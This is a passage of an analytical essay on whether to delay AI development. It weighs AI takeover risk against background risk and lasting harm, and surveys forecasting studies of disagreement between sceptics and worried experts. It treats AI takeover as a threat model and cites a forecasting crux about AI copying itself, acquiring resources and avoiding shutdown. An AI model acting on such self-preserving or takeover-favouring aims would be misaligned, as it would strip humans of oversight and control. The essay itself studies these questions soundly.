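| Takeover risk without the delay | 20% | 5% |
| Takeover risk with the delay | 10% | 4% |
| w | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| h | 0.1% a year | 0.2% a year |
| L | 1% | 2% |
| Gain from the delay | 9 points | 0.5 points |
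| Loss from the delay | 2 points | 4 points |
| Verdict | delay | speed |

The first person would switch to favoring speed if the delay removed less than about 2.2 percentage points of takeover risk. With the other numbers fixed, they would also switch if w were above 0.8, background risk were above 0.8 percent a year, or L were above 8 percent.

Better safety research alone can't change the second person's mind, because the delay would have to remove 8 points of takeover risk and there are only 5 to remove. If they came to believe that a well-designed delay had no net chance of causing lasting harm, the delay would break even by removing 4 of the 5 points.

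The test compares ten years of delay with none, so it doesn't show how long the best delay would be. If safety work kept halving the first person's risk every ten years, and a longer delay didn't raise L, the best delay would be about 37 years. For the second person, no length of delay would help at the assumed rate of progress, because even the first year would add 0.2 points of background risk while removing about 0.11 points of takeover risk, worth 0.055 points of the future's value.

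The test also adds chances that should be multiplied. This matters little in these two cases, where the exact net results are a gain of 7.2 points instead of 7 and a loss of 3.4 instead of 3.5. But it matters a lot when takeover is nearly certain. Suppose a ten-year delay cuts the risk from 99 to 97 percent, w is 0, and h and L are the same as the first person's. The test gives a tie, at 2 points each. In fact, the delay nearly triples the chance of a good future, from 1 percent to 2.9 percent, because a pandemic or a permanent ban does little further harm if the future was almost certainly lost anyway.

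### Where the known positions fall

Few people who argue about pace have stated all the numbers the test needs.

| Position | Takeover risk | w | Background risk | L | View on pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2003 | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated | safety before speed |
| Bostrom, 2026 | tries many values | not used | expects it to rise | lists dangers without figures | often fast development, then a short pause, for existing people |
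| Barnett | not stated | plausibly about 1 | not stated | not stated | speed |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | not stated | not stated | about 0.1% a year in 2024, peaking around 2049 | not stated | usually speed, if all technologies move together |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | almost certain doom | not stated | not stated | not stated | a ban with no end date |
| Ord | about one in six over a century for all man-made catastrophes | not stated | included in the one in six | not stated | no verdict on AI |

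Bostrom's 2003 argument uses only Δp and c, so almost any safety gain justifies a delay. This test can't classify his 2026 paper, which is about what is best for people now alive. He does say there that existential risk from other sources looks likely to increase as new technologies appear. That would be a reason for speed on the impersonal view, but he doesn't estimate the size of the increase.

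Barnett's position depends mainly on w being close to 1. He also thinks a delay may only postpone the loss of human control, which would make the lasting Δp small. Changing his conclusion on the impersonal view would require persuading him on both points.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model includes a background risk but no takeover risk, so it can't show whether delaying AI alone is worthwhile. Their simulated ten-year leap in all technology raises the chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points, and a ten-year setback would presumably lower it by about as much. Delaying AI would be worthwhile even if it caused that setback, provided it cut the risk of a worthless takeover by one percentage point and L was close to zero.

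The 99 percent example shows why the estimates of background risk and lasting harm hardly matter for Yudkowsky and Soares. They only need to believe that a delay can make success noticeably more likely. Ord's one in six is a large risk, but we can't tell from it how much of that risk a delay would remove, and his essay on advancing progress takes no side on AI.

The number most often missing is Δp. Bostrom's 2026 paper shows how far a delay would cut the risk at various rates of safety progress, but those rates are assumptions. The closest thing to an outside estimate is in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute. In May and June 2026, the institute asked a panel how likely AI was to cause, by 2100, a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 2 percent if AI progress until 2030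 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid.

Using the 8-point difference as Δp would be a mistake. Progress might be slow because AI turned out to be harder to build than expected, which would make the world safer in ways that a deliberate delay can't reproduce. Also, a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave most of the future intact. But both optimistic and pessimistic panellists said that rapid progress gives society less time to adapt, and a delay could help with that.

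The same survey suggests that h is lower than either person in the example assumes. With rapid progress, the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15 percent by 2100. That leaves roughly 5 points for causes other than AI, or less than 0.07 percent a year. Most events that kill a tenth of humanity would also not be existential. But the second person would choose speed even with no background risk, because an L of 2 percent outweighs a gain of half a point.

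### What happened when opponents talked

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice tried to bring estimates like these together through long, careful discussion. In 2022, 169 forecasters took part in a tournament about threats to humanity. According to Hadshar, 80 were superforecasters, generalists with excellent records of prediction, and 89 were experts. They had incentives to share their best arguments, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

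The second attempt, in April and May 2023, concentrated on AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, brought together 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried expert 31. The groups also looked for cruxes, questions due to be resolved by 2030 whose answers would change their estimates the most.

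At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried expert gave 25 percent. By the end, the figures were 0.12 percent and 20 percent. Even this small convergence was partly due to outside events. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

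Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Disagreements about the next few years don't explain most of it either. One of the best cruxes was whether independent testers would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow a typical gap of 22.7 points to about 21.5.

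The groups were much closer about the distant future. Both groups expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically valuable mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the worried experts a 40 percent chance, that AI would have severe effects within the next thousand years, such as halving the population or making most lives miserable. But the median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median worried expert expected this in 2045. People can therefore agree that AI is very dangerous in the long run and still disagree about whether to delay it by ten years now, because a delay would probably do little about a danger four centuries away.

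The two groups also started from different general beliefs about the world. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried experts thought about what happened to large mammals when humans arrived.

Some sceptics denied that the gap should matter for policy. One wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought governments should respond in the same way to 1 percent and 25 percent. They may be right about spending on safety, but the gap does matter for delay. If AI would end the background risk and that risk is 0.1 percent a year, completely removing a 1 percent risk would justify a delay of at most about ten years. Removing a 0.12 percent risk, the sceptics' median, would justify little more than one year.

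The study also defines catastrophe more narrowly than takeover. Its definition covers extinction, or a collapse in population or output lasting at least a million years. An AI that ruled over several billion people wouldn't count, so someone using the test would have to add that risk separately.

### Whether later evidence favours either side

The two groups' forecasting records so far don't show which is right about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing near-term accuracy in the existential risk* checked 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well, and both had underestimated AI progress. Their shared mistake is a reason to expect AI sooner than either group did.

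New evidence may narrow disagreements more effectively than argument. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), people who had rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale rated it again nine months later. The average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, which halved the difference between the groups. But most individuals moved by less than a level, and people who agree that AI will be important may still disagree about whether it will be deadly.

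### Facts, causes and values

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI into chains of premises, including unstated ones. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for the points where each pair first diverged.

About 40 percent of these points concerned cause and effect, 26 percent forecasts, 19 percent present facts and 11 percent values. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable. But LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks that good AI systems can contain bad ones, while Yampolskiy expects AI systems to modify themselves and to fail in ways that allow no second chance.

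These findings support the idea that most of the dispute is about Δp. But the method could easily miss differences in values that matter to longtermists. Two guests can both call extinction unacceptable even if one is thinking of eight billion people and the other of 10^45. The guests were also discussing how dangerous AI is, which is only part of deciding how fast to build it.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those he contacted, and asked them directly about pace. He found two clusters of belief. Experts who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to want human-level AI sooner, and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to want more caution. Experts who wanted human-level AI soon averaged 3.4 on a five-point scale of agreement with "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", while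 those who never wanted it averaged 1.8.

The least worried experts also knew the least about AI safety research. Field suggests that explaining its basic concepts would help. It might, but people who are already worried have more reason to learn about the subject, so ignorance may not explain why the others are less worried. The sceptics who spent 80 hours on the subject in 2023 barely changed their views.

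People who give the same number can also mean different things by it. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports a February 2026 poll of 59 people at a meeting on existential risk. Asked for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, they gave a median answer of 25 percent, with a range from 5 to 95 percent. One respondent put extinction below 10 percent and thought disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another didn't count an outcome as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence. In the test's terms, these people were mixing p with w. Commenters pointed out that the meeting mostly attracted people who were already worried, so the median is weak evidence of what experts in general think.

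### How two people can find their crux

Two people who disagree about speed should first agree on which delay they are evaluating. "Slowing AI down" could mean a three-month pause by one company or a fifty-year treaty, and each requires separate estimates of Δp and L. They also have to agree on what would count as a takeover.

Each person should then write down every number in the test before hearing the other's. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own members would change their minds. Following well-informed friends can be sensible, but two people who repeat their friends' estimates will learn little from comparing them.

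Next, they should borrow each other's estimates one at a time. This is what happens to the two people in the example:

| Borrowed estimate | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | delay (9 against 2) | speed (0.5 against 4) |
| Both takeover risks | speed (0.9 against 2) | delay (5 against 4) |
| w | delay (5 against 2) | speed (0.9 against 4) |
| h | delay (9 against 3) | speed (0.5 against 3) |
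| L | delay (9 against 3) | speed (0.5 against 3) |

They reach different verdicts because they disagree about both parts of Δp, so arguing about machine consciousness wouldn't change either verdict. The first person thinks AI is four times as dangerous as the second does, and that the delay would remove half of the danger, while the second thinks it would remove a fifth. Adopting only one of the other's estimates wouldn't change either person's mind, so they have to discuss both.

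They can then look for evidence that would settle the crux, and check whether any likely answer would change what they want to do. Rosenberg and colleagues give examples of how the answer to a good question might change someone's estimate. A worried person at 25 percent might drop to 6.2 percent or rise to 29.7 percent, depending on the answer. A sceptic at 1 percent might rise to 3.37 percent or fall to 0.41 percent.

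Those are large changes in belief, but they might not affect the decision. Suppose a ten-year delay would halve the risk, w is 0.1, and the delay loses 2 points. The delay is then worthwhile if the starting risk is above about 4.4 percent. The worried person's estimate would be above that threshold after either answer, and the sceptic's would be below it. A question that could move someone's estimate from 6 to 3 percent would be more useful to them, because it could change their decision.

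They shouldn't expect to end up agreeing. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had done joint research with their opponents said that beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said they hadn't, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did, which could be valuable here too. For example, two people might find that they both support a pause after a dangerous system exists but disagree about stopping earlier.

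### When the disagreement is about values

If two people accept the same estimates and still disagree, they probably differ in values. Suppose someone who cares only about people now alive adopts the first person's numbers. A ten-year delay removes 10 points of takeover risk, which is worth 10 points to existing people if a takeover would kill them all. But if AI could prevent all deaths as soon as it arrived, nearly 8 percent of them would die because of the delay. Adding the background risk and the chance of lasting harm brings the loss to almost 10 points. For this person the gain and the loss are about equal, whereas the first person counts a gain of 9 points and a loss of 2.

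The tie would become a clear case for speed if a takeover left many people alive and well. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* quotes Ryan Greenblatt's guess that about half of the people alive at the time would die. If he is right, the delay would gain only 5 points.

Imaginary cases can reveal other differences. If someone who wants delay keeps w at 0 even when assuming that the AI systems are certainly conscious, happy and eager to create more happy beings, the objection isn't based on doubts about machine minds. If someone still wants speed when assuming that there is no background risk and no chance that a delay would become permanent, that person is probably thinking of the people who would die during the delay. Someone who would refuse a launch with a tiny risk until most of the world had voted for it, however long that took, cares about consent in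 a way the test leaves out.

A person's stated values can also be misleading. Someone may claim to hold the impersonal view but become much less willing to wait when a parent falls ill. That person gives existing people more weight than the test does, and should count their deaths explicitly instead of raising the estimate of h to get the desired answer.

More evidence about AI won't resolve a difference like this, but the two people may still be able to bargain, as Koçak and colleagues suggest for conflicts over values. Someone who mainly fears losing the long-run future could support far more spending on medicine for the old in exchange for a longer delay, since slower ageing would reduce what existing people lose by waiting.
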